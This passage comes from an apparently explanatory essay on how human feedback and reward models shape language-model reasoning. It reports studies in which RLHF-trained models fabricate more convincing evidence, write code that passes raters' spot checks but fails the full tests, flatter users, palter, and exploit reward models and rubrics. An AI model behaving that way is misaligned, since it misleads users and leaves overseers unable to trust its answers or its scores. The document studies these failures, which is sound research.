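Post-training still made a large difference. For SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, the pre-trained version's score kept rising until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, where it peaked at 58.4%. That is roughly the size of the model itself, so reaching the peak meant replacing practically all its parameters, which is not a superficial change. After post-training, the model reached 82.8%, and making the program longer than about a kilobyte hardly helped.

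Vergara-Browne and colleagues also count only the bits in the final program, not the data and computation used to find it. A short program can still be hard to find. Post-training does this kind of search once and stores the result in the model, so that users don't have to do it themselves.

Their figures are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist. Both post-trained models had also trained on GSM8K's training problems, which could explain part of their advantage. Post-training here covers every stage after pre-training, so the results don't show how much preference training contributed.

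### Whether a model can surpass its raters

If human feedback mainly elicits abilities, a model shouldn't be limited to what its raters can do. OpenAI researchers tested this with a small model in the rater's place. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained the small model on correct labels for a task. It then labelled new examples, with mistakes, and they trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. They measured success as the share of the gap that the student recovered:

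(student's score − small model's score) / (score with correct labels − small model's score)

If the small model scores 60%, the student 75% and the comparison copy 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two. A student that copied its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

Students almost always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. The strongest student recovered about 25% with the weakest teacher, but nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also rewarded it for keeping its own confident predictions when they conflicted with the labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the teacher was slightly weaker, and almost nothing when it was much weaker.

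This can work because mistakes without a pattern are hard to learn. If a teacher is right 70% of the time and wrong at random, a student that looks for a simple rule will tend to find the correct one, particularly if it already learned the relevant concepts in pre-training. But if the teacher is wrong whenever the wrong answer is longer, the student can learn that pattern too. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between teacher and student was large, though, the student's accuracy often began to fall before it had gone through the data once, as it started to fit the mistakes too. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, also warns against training too long on weak labels and finds that the teacher's accuracy and calibration limit the student.

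Results were worst on the task closest to RLHF, in which the small model labelled which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. The student usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its basic form will probably work poorly for models far beyond human ability. They didn't run the reinforcement learning step, in which training a policy against the reward model would tend to exploit that model's errors. Their set-up may also be too easy, because the large model's pre-training text already contained human-level work on similar tasks, and no such text exists for abilities beyond ours.

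*Trust Functions* (2026) later improved on these figures by training a separate network to predict, from the small model's internal activity, which of its labels are correct, and discarding the doubtful ones. On tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained on the remaining labels matched, and sometimes beat, students trained on correct labels. The network presumably has to be trained on some questions with known answers, which may be the hardest thing to obtain for problems that people can't solve.

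### Learning from two poor answers

A model may not need good answers to learn from, as long as it is trained on pairs in which one answer is better than the other. To test this, Geng and colleagues repeated Tülu 3's preference training without the large models or the GPT-4o scores. A small model wrote every preferred answer, and an even smaller one wrote every rejected answer. The researchers assumed that the bigger model's answer was better, without having anyone judge the pairs.

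| Source of the preferred answers | Its own GSM8K score | Tülu 3 before | Tülu 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, paired with 0.5B | 66.2% | 76.0% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, paired with 1B | 75.7% | 76.0% | 81.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, paired with 1.5B | 77.7% | 76.0% | 83.4% |
| Original Tülu 3 data, mostly from larger models | – | 76.0% | 84.2% |

In the first two rows, the model improved by comparing answers from models weaker than itself. Across 11 benchmarks, the best of the small pairs matched the original data, averaging 63.4 against 63.0. Imitating weaker models doesn't bring the same improvement. In an earlier experiment with answers from weak models, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

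Geng and colleagues explain this with a simple classifier, in which a model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on its angle to the correct direction. Suppose the cosine of this angle is 0.8 for the student, 0.3 for the better teacher and 0.1 for the worse one. Imitating the better teacher would pull the student away from the correct direction. Training the student to prefer the better teacher to the worse one moves it along the difference between them, which has a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 towards the correct direction. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, but in a space with many dimensions these rarely line up with the student's own. The student therefore improves at first, but too much training would eventually teach it the teachers' errors.

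DPO can push a model too far in the direction its training pairs favor. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B normally put about six bold headings in an answer. After DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81 and turned almost every word into a heading.

The evidence on mathematics is also weaker than the averages suggest. On MATH, Tülu 3 started at 31.2%, while the small models that wrote the preferred answers scored between 39.6% and 63.1%. Its improvement there doesn't show that a student can surpass its teachers, so the evidence on reasoning comes mainly from GSM8K. A clear difference in quality between the paired answers doesn't guarantee a gain either. Tülu 3 got worse when trained to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, perhaps because DPO made the rejected answers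 less likely even though they were better than Tülu 3's own. The experiment also used no human raters, so it shows that weak comparisons can be enough, but not that human comparisons are.

### Rewarding the answer and getting the thinking

Training on raters' preferences may also improve reasoning that the raters never see. Bhaskar and colleagues had models write out a long train of thought before each answer, then gave only the answer to a reward model trained on preferences. For each model, they trained a matching one by ordinary RLHF, with the same prompts and reward model but no train of thought.

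Thinking helped most in conversation. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks with thinking and 35.8 without. This small model beat GPT-4o on two of the three. Language models graded these benchmarks, but human judges in a separate test also preferred a thinking model to the matching model without thinking.

Reinforcement learning also changed the content of the thinking. Before it, the model tended to outline sections and work through them in order. Afterwards, it more often began by listing the constraints in the request, and it went back to revise earlier parts of its plan. The reward model scored none of this directly. The planning spread because it led to answers that scored well, so on these tasks the model learned how to meet a standard set by the preferences. Some of the planning came from Google's Gemini, because most of the models were first trained to imitate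 examples it had written. But thinking also helped when the researchers skipped that step and started from base models, raising Llama's chat average from 9.8 to 15.6.

The gains didn't extend to every kind of reasoning. The thinking models did not do substantially better than the others on MATH-500, a selection of competition problems. When Bhaskar and colleagues switched to a newer, stronger reward model, the chat average of a thinking Llama model rose from 35.4 to 39.0, but its score on MMLU-Redux, a knowledge test, fell from 61.7 to 47.7. Mathematics and chat both improved when they made half of the training prompts mathematics problems and rewarded correct solutions.

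## Answers that look right to raters

A reward model's score can rise because answers have become more accurate, or only because they have become more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a rater approves of it, and how highly the reward model scores it. RLHF directly raises only the score. Approval should rise with the score because the reward model was trained on raters' judgments, and correctness should rise with approval because raters usually prefer correct answers, but either link can fail.

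If the first fails, the policy earns high scores with answers people dislike, such as strings of repeated tokens, and the developer can see the problem. If the second fails, the problem is much harder to notice. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Raters approve 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. After training, the model still gets 50 right but argues more persuasively, and raters approve 42 of the right answers and 32 of the wrong ones. Approval has risen from 60% to 74%, so a developer who relies on raters would think the model had improved.

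### An experiment with hurried raters

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect on two tasks where they could check the answers independently. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages came from QuALITY, a reading test with texts of about 5,000 tokens. Groups of readers with no time limit had settled the correct answers. In the second, a model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a set of programming challenges with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

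Llama 2 answered the reading questions and DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs, both in versions with seven billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate good examples and then went through reinforcement learning. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they simulated one. Raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the simulated reward was 1 if a program passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between the raters themselves.

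People then judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 raters hired through Upwork had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, reward from QuALITY judgements | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programming, simulated reward |
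|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved with any of the rewards. With the first reward, raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the later ones (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort.

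The reading model made up evidence both before and after reinforcement learning, but the evidence it made up afterward was more convincing. In a wrong answer about open-access journals, it gave quotations full of figures in billions of dollars, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. One program written after reinforcement learning passed every test the rater thought of but only 26.8% of the full tests. The program written for the same problem before reinforcement learning passed 58.3%, and its clear layout made its mistake easy to find.

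As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and wrong answers misled raters far less often. The reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing, because this reward depended only on which answer it chose. So the flawed rewards made wrong answers more persuasive, which reinforcement learning doesn't do by itself.

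The models were small, though, and a stronger one might have found it easier to earn reward by being right. The simulated reward for code depended only on two easy tests. The raters were also in a hurry, since a 5,000-token passage normally takes about 15 minutes to read. But Wen and colleagues point out that much of the feedback developers use comes from anonymous visitors who may spend only a minute on a judgement.

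### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, describe a more serious problem. When they trained a reading model with the experiment's original code, it chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The code cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens, and GPT-4o rated the remaining text insufficient to settle the question in 86% to 89% of cases. The reward model received none of the story. The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise one, so the policy could learn little except how to sound convincing.

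Chandna and colleagues repaired the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts much longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Llama 3.1 could probably already answer many of these questions, so elicitation may account for much of that gain. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the score rose. They had little computing power and didn't repeat the human study or test the other two rewards.

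In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say that training software often shortens inputs. They also say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model trained on QuALITY judgements, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. That is reasonable to study, but according to Chandna and colleagues, the original paper mentioned neither limitation and presented the set-up as standard practice. The reading results therefore show what happens when a reward can't depend on correctness, and are weak evidence about RLHF in which raters can check at least some answers.

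The programming result is more reliable. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept the general risk and say that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Even a reward model that tracks quality becomes less reliable as training optimises answers more strongly for its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying people for every judgement, they replaced the raters with a reward model of six billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices between answers. As they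 optimised answers against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose at first and then fell.

They optimised in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the change in true quality, R, followed these curves:

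Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and β sets how quickly the model's errors cancel the gains. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) If α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n quality peaks at d = α/2β = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers, with a gain of 1.25. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a gain of only 1.16, even though the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

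Random errors in the reward model can't fully explain the fall in quality. If each score is true quality plus random error, choosing the highest score partly selects lucky errors. When quality and error both follow a bell curve with the same spread, only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality, but quality still keeps rising. For it to fall, the errors must depend on the kind of answer that optimisation favours. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons in which no answer was very long may learn that longer answers are better, and then score very long ones too highly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect reward doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. Scoring every answer too high by the same amount, for instance, does no harm, because only the gaps between scores matter.

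In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, because it didn't improve quality at any given distance from the starting model. Collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model can also slow over-optimisation, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, the benefit shrinks with each round. DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging quality.

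Gains grow slowly as comparisons are added. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show in a simplified model that the best achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model. Once K exceeds log M, raising it further brings no benefit. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. When the researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, it fitted well, although log M without the square root fitted almost as well.

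Training with a more accurate judge doesn't always produce a better model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used language models to judge pairs of stories and trained writer models on those choices. Judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate on stories written by people than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered at once produced the better writer, as measured by a larger model used as the standard. One writer trained with a reasoning judge reached an Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the writer at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with its final version.

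The standard in this study was also a judge that answered at once, so it may have favoured judges of its own kind. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare stories from two of the pairings, the writers trained by the quick judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one of those pairings, 94% of the stories by the quick judge's writer began with the same line, so a high rating evidently didn't require much variety.

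### What raters reward by mistake

Raters under time pressure rely on features that are easier to notice than mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd workers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most written by models, and another group to rate the texts' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the prompt lowered it much less.

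In a second experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions that made models write either cautiously or assertively. They checked a sample of the answers carefully themselves and found that crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowd workers thought the cautious answers contained more. A reward model trained on the crowd workers' judgements would therefore learn to penalise caution as a sign of error.

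Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), though better answers may have sounded more assertive. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models did at the same quality rating. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, because the models differed in many other ways.

A model can also easily make its answers longer. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute the preference partly to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. A developer can penalise length during training, but when *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested such a correction, over-optimisation continued and may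 have become worse. A penalty may also remove some useful reasoning, because a longer answer can be better when it includes a step that the reader needs.

Raters also tend to favour answers that agree with the person asking, as Sharma and colleagues found in Anthropic's preference data. They also found that optimising for a learned preference score sometimes made answers less truthful and more agreeable, according to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). This harms reasoning directly, because a model may abandon a correct conclusion when a user objects. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that models trained this way also become indifferent to truth. Its examples include vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

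### GPT-4's lost calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and compared the probability the model gave each option with how often that option was correct. The two matched closely for the base model but much less closely after post-training.

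Reweighting can make a model overconfident even when it makes its answers more accurate. For example, a base model might give its top option a probability of 70% on each of 100 two-option questions, and that option might be correct on 70 of them. If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, it will be right 58% of the time on average. If the reward model always scores the same option higher, and training multiplies that option's odds by 7.4, its probability rises to about 95% and accuracy rises to 68%. But the top option is still correct on only 70 of the 100 questions, so the model's probabilities now greatly overstate how reliable it is.

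OpenAI doesn't say whether this is what happened to GPT-4. Its report does show that GPT-4's answers became much more truthful after RLHF on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while post-training made its probabilities less reliable. Users can use a calibrated model's probabilities to decide which answers to check. If training makes them less reliable, wrong answers become harder to spot, even if there are fewer of them.

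### A flattering update and a flattering ranking

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automatic tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

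Chandna and colleagues stress that users' ratings differ from those of paid raters. Someone who asks whether their business plan is good has a personal stake in the answer and usually hasn't been told to check it. A paid rater at least has a reason to look for mistakes. The episode is therefore strong evidence that training on users' approval is dangerous, but weaker evidence about RLHF with trained raters.

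The same month, Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a Chatbot Arena score that put it in second place. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released for download. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. When they added the released version, it ranked far lower. The two versions were closely related, so the difference in rank mostly shows how much a developer can gain by tuning a model for visitors' votes, and isn't evidence that the experimental version reasoned better.

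### Helping raters find mistakes

Giving raters more time or hiring better ones could help. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a trained and well-motivated group, and their careful checks found errors that crowd workers had missed. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or compare raters of different skill, so their study can't show how much either would help. On reading questions, their raters used the full three minutes both before and after reinforcement learning, which suggests that the limit mattered. Some developers also give graders a rubric so that their verdicts are less likely to depend on style.

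Chatbot Arena has tried to correct for style after people vote. Its adjusted ranking adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in length and formatting:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γ · z)))

Here s is a model's strength, z is how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is, and γ is estimated from the votes. If A's answers win only because they are longer, the γ term accounts for the advantage and A's estimated strength falls. When the Arena introduced the adjustment in 2024, some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. But the formula can correct only for features that someone has thought to measure, so it doesn't remove the advantage a false claim gets from a confident tone.

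AI systems can also help raters find mistakes. In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. For naturally occurring mistakes in ChatGPT's code, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid reviewers but invented some. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

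Another method is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Khan and colleagues tried this in 2024 with QuALITY questions. Like Wen and colleagues' reward model, the judges had no access to the passage, but they could read each debater's objections to the other, and software marked which quotations came from the text. The judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when people had only the question.

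Wen and colleagues note that few studies have tested such assistance on subtle, misleading errors. They tried one automatic method, a small classifier based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own programming model.

Newer models may be more useful to reviewers. A reader of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique by Chandna and colleagues, asked Anthropic's Fable 5 to look for bugs in Wen and colleagues' code. The model found the shortened inputs and a few other possible bugs, which the reader hadn't checked. The critique was already public, so this doesn't reliably test whether the model could have found the problem first.

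## Human feedback on reasoning steps and expert grading rubrics

A comparison of two answers records which one a rater preferred but not what was wrong with the other. Developers can also ask people to find the faulty step in a solution or to write down what a good answer must contain. Such feedback is the most promising way for human judgement to improve reasoning because it is about the reasoning itself.

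### Marking the wrong line

Suppose a jacket costs $100, a shop takes 20% off, and delivery costs $5. A model works out the total in three steps:

1. A 20% discount means taking $20 off the price of any item.
2. $100 − $20 = $80.
3. $80 + $5 = $85.

The answer is right, but step 1 is false. On a $50 jacket the discount would be $10, so a model that made the same mistake there would get the total wrong. A program that compares the final answer with 85 would give the solution full reward, while a person marking each line should catch the mistake. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example, in which a model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the correct total of 12 masks in two days.

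The annotators read each problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, then marked the model's first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Every step before the mark counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect.

A grader who marks the first mistake in a ten-step solution has 11 options, the ten steps and "no mistake", so the mark carries up to about 3.5 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two answers. The mark also shows the reward model which step was wrong. Identifying that step is known as credit assignment, and Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute its difficulty to rewards that arrive only at the end of an answer.

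Developers use the marks to train a step reward model, which estimates after each line of a solution the probability that the line is correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. If the three jacket steps get 0.2, 0.95 and 0.98, the solution scores 0.19. A solution that starts with "20% of $100 is $20" might get 0.97, 0.98 and 0.98, for a score of 0.93. The step reward model can score solutions to new problems without human marking or a known answer. Developers can then pick the highest-scoring of many solutions, which leaves the model that wrote them unchanged, or use the scores as rewards to train that model.

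### Better choices or a better model

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested both uses on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They started with a 70-billion-parameter model and collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model on labels from automatic checks of final answers. The table shows the percentage of problems with a wrong final answer.

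| Model | One answer | Most common of 96 answers | Reward model helps choose from 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of worked solutions | 41.1 | 22.3 | 14.1 |
| Then rewarded for right answers | 35.0 | 20.2 | 14.2 |
| Then trained with step reward model | 34.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 |
| Then trained with outcome reward model | 31.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing among multiple answers. When a reward model chose from 96 attempts, the imitation-trained model's error rate fell from 41.1% to 14.1% with no further training. Reinforcement learning with the step reward model reduced the error rate for single answers to 34.4%, but rewarding correct answers worked almost as well, and using the outcome reward model worked better.

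Human step labels helped more with the reasoning than with the final answers. When the imitation-trained model's most common answer was correct, 11.4% of solutions still contained a wrong step. That fell to 3.5% when the step reward model helped choose the answer. The outcome reward model came close, at 4.4%, and the estimates are rough. The 3.5% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on how one treats disagreements between annotators.

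The outcome reward model did so well because it had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is simpler than working out the answer. They started the step reward model from a copy of the outcome reward model, so the step model's results don't isolate the effect of the human step labels.

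Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used much more feedback and harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid but unhelpful step. The researchers mostly chose solutions with wrong answers that the current reward model had rated highly, because these exposed its mistakes. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way reduced the number of labels needed for the same performance by a factor of about 2.6.

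To test the step reward model, Lightman and colleagues had a model based on GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 other problems. The step reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer. On questions from exams published after the GPT-4-based model's pre-training, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also trained small ones on identical solutions. Those trained on step labels still did clearly better, although these labels came from the large step reward model rather than people.

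These gains all come from choosing among solutions the model generated, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning. The step reward model often picked out correct solutions to problems that the GPT-4-based model solved only a few per cent of the time. Human labels therefore helped to find good reasoning that the model seldom produced, but the experiment doesn't show whether they could teach the model to reason better.

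### Why developers turned to automatic labels

Marking hundreds of thousands of steps is expensive, and the annotators need to understand the mathematics. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a cheaper method. Software cuts a solution off after a given step and has a model finish it several times. If any of these completions reaches the known answer, the step counts as correct. With eight completions per check, testing every step of a 16-step solution takes 128 completions. The paper's method repeatedly halves the part of the solution that contains the first error, which reduces the total to about 32.

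This method would pass step 1 of the jacket solution, because completions that start from it reach $85. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how much such errors matter. They trained step reward models on labels from three sources, then tested how well the models found the first wrong step in a solution and chose the best of eight solutions. The error-finding test was scored from 0 to 100 by combining accuracy on flawed and correct solutions.

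| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding the wrong step | Right answers after choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (OpenAI's data) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| None (most common answer) | – | – | 66.2% |

The human-labeled dataset was the smallest but the best for finding mistakes. It was no better than the others for choosing answers, partly because that test counts only final answers. A reward model that rightly rejects the jacket solution gets no credit, and may lose a point if it picks a solution with a different answer. The human labels were also for solutions by OpenAI's model, while the test used solutions by Alibaba's Qwen.

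Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, keeping only the examples where both placed the mistake in the same spot. A reward model with seven billion parameters trained on these labels scored 73.5 at finding mistakes, compared with 56.5 for one trained on human labels. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model instructed to look for mistakes, scored 87.9. So by early 2025, developers had less reason to pay people to mark steps in mathematics, although the study didn't compare the models with human markers directly.

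Developers also worried about training a policy on a step reward model's scores. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies can exploit the model's systematic errors without reasoning any better. DeepSeek tried step reward models early in R1's development but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises DeepSeek's reasons: steps are hard to define outside mathematics, their correctness is hard to judge, and the reward model is open to exploitation and needs retraining. The company relied on checking final answers instead. It did use a learned reward model for helpfulness, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the policy learned to exploit that model, which can worsen performance on complex reasoning.

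Checking only final answers doesn't catch faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that it also encourages models to guess and check, since a lucky guess gets the same reward as a derivation. Some developers therefore combine the answer check with written criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes one method that takes away reward for spurious steps in mathematics even when the final answer is right.

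### From a rubric to a reward

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain or avoid. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody, the co-founder of Mercor, compares it to the list a professor might use to grade essays. Where taste can't be written down as a rubric, he suggests going back to comparing answers with each other.

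Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give an example from chemistry. The prompt asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and what part solubility constants and emulsifiers play. In training, they gave each criterion a weight according to whether it was essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). The reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all of them:

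reward = Σ w · c / Σ w

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. Suppose answer A is short and correct, while answer B is long and covers nearly everything but wrongly concludes that benzene is the better solvent.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Contrasts polar ethanol with non-polar benzene | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
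| Discusses solubility constants | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains the effect of emulsifiers | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Justifies the difference from chemical properties | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids treating boric acid as an ionic compound | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds further examples or detail | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The wrong answer scores higher. A developer could address this by giving the conclusion more weight, or by having the grader read the whole rubric and give one overall rating, so that the grader can treat a wrong conclusion as decisive. The overall rating worked best in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments.

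During training, the policy generates 16 answers to each prompt without seeing the rubric. A language model, in this case GPT-4o-mini, grades them against the rubric. The policy receives only the scores, so it has to learn by trial and error which answers score well.

The best-known collection of expert criteria is HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for it. Gunjal and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B on 3,500 of its prompts and tested them on another 1,000.

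| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's rating, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a language model, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a language model, with reference answers | 35.9% |

Training models against an expert's criteria worked much better than training them to copy an expert's answers. But HealthBench grades answers by rubric, which favours models trained on similar rubrics. GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, avoids this problem. Models trained with science rubrics scored up to 7% higher there, in relative terms, than models trained on plain ratings. This gain is smaller, but it is better evidence of improved reasoning.

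### How models exploit rubrics

The grader can make mistakes, and the rubric can leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two problems. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

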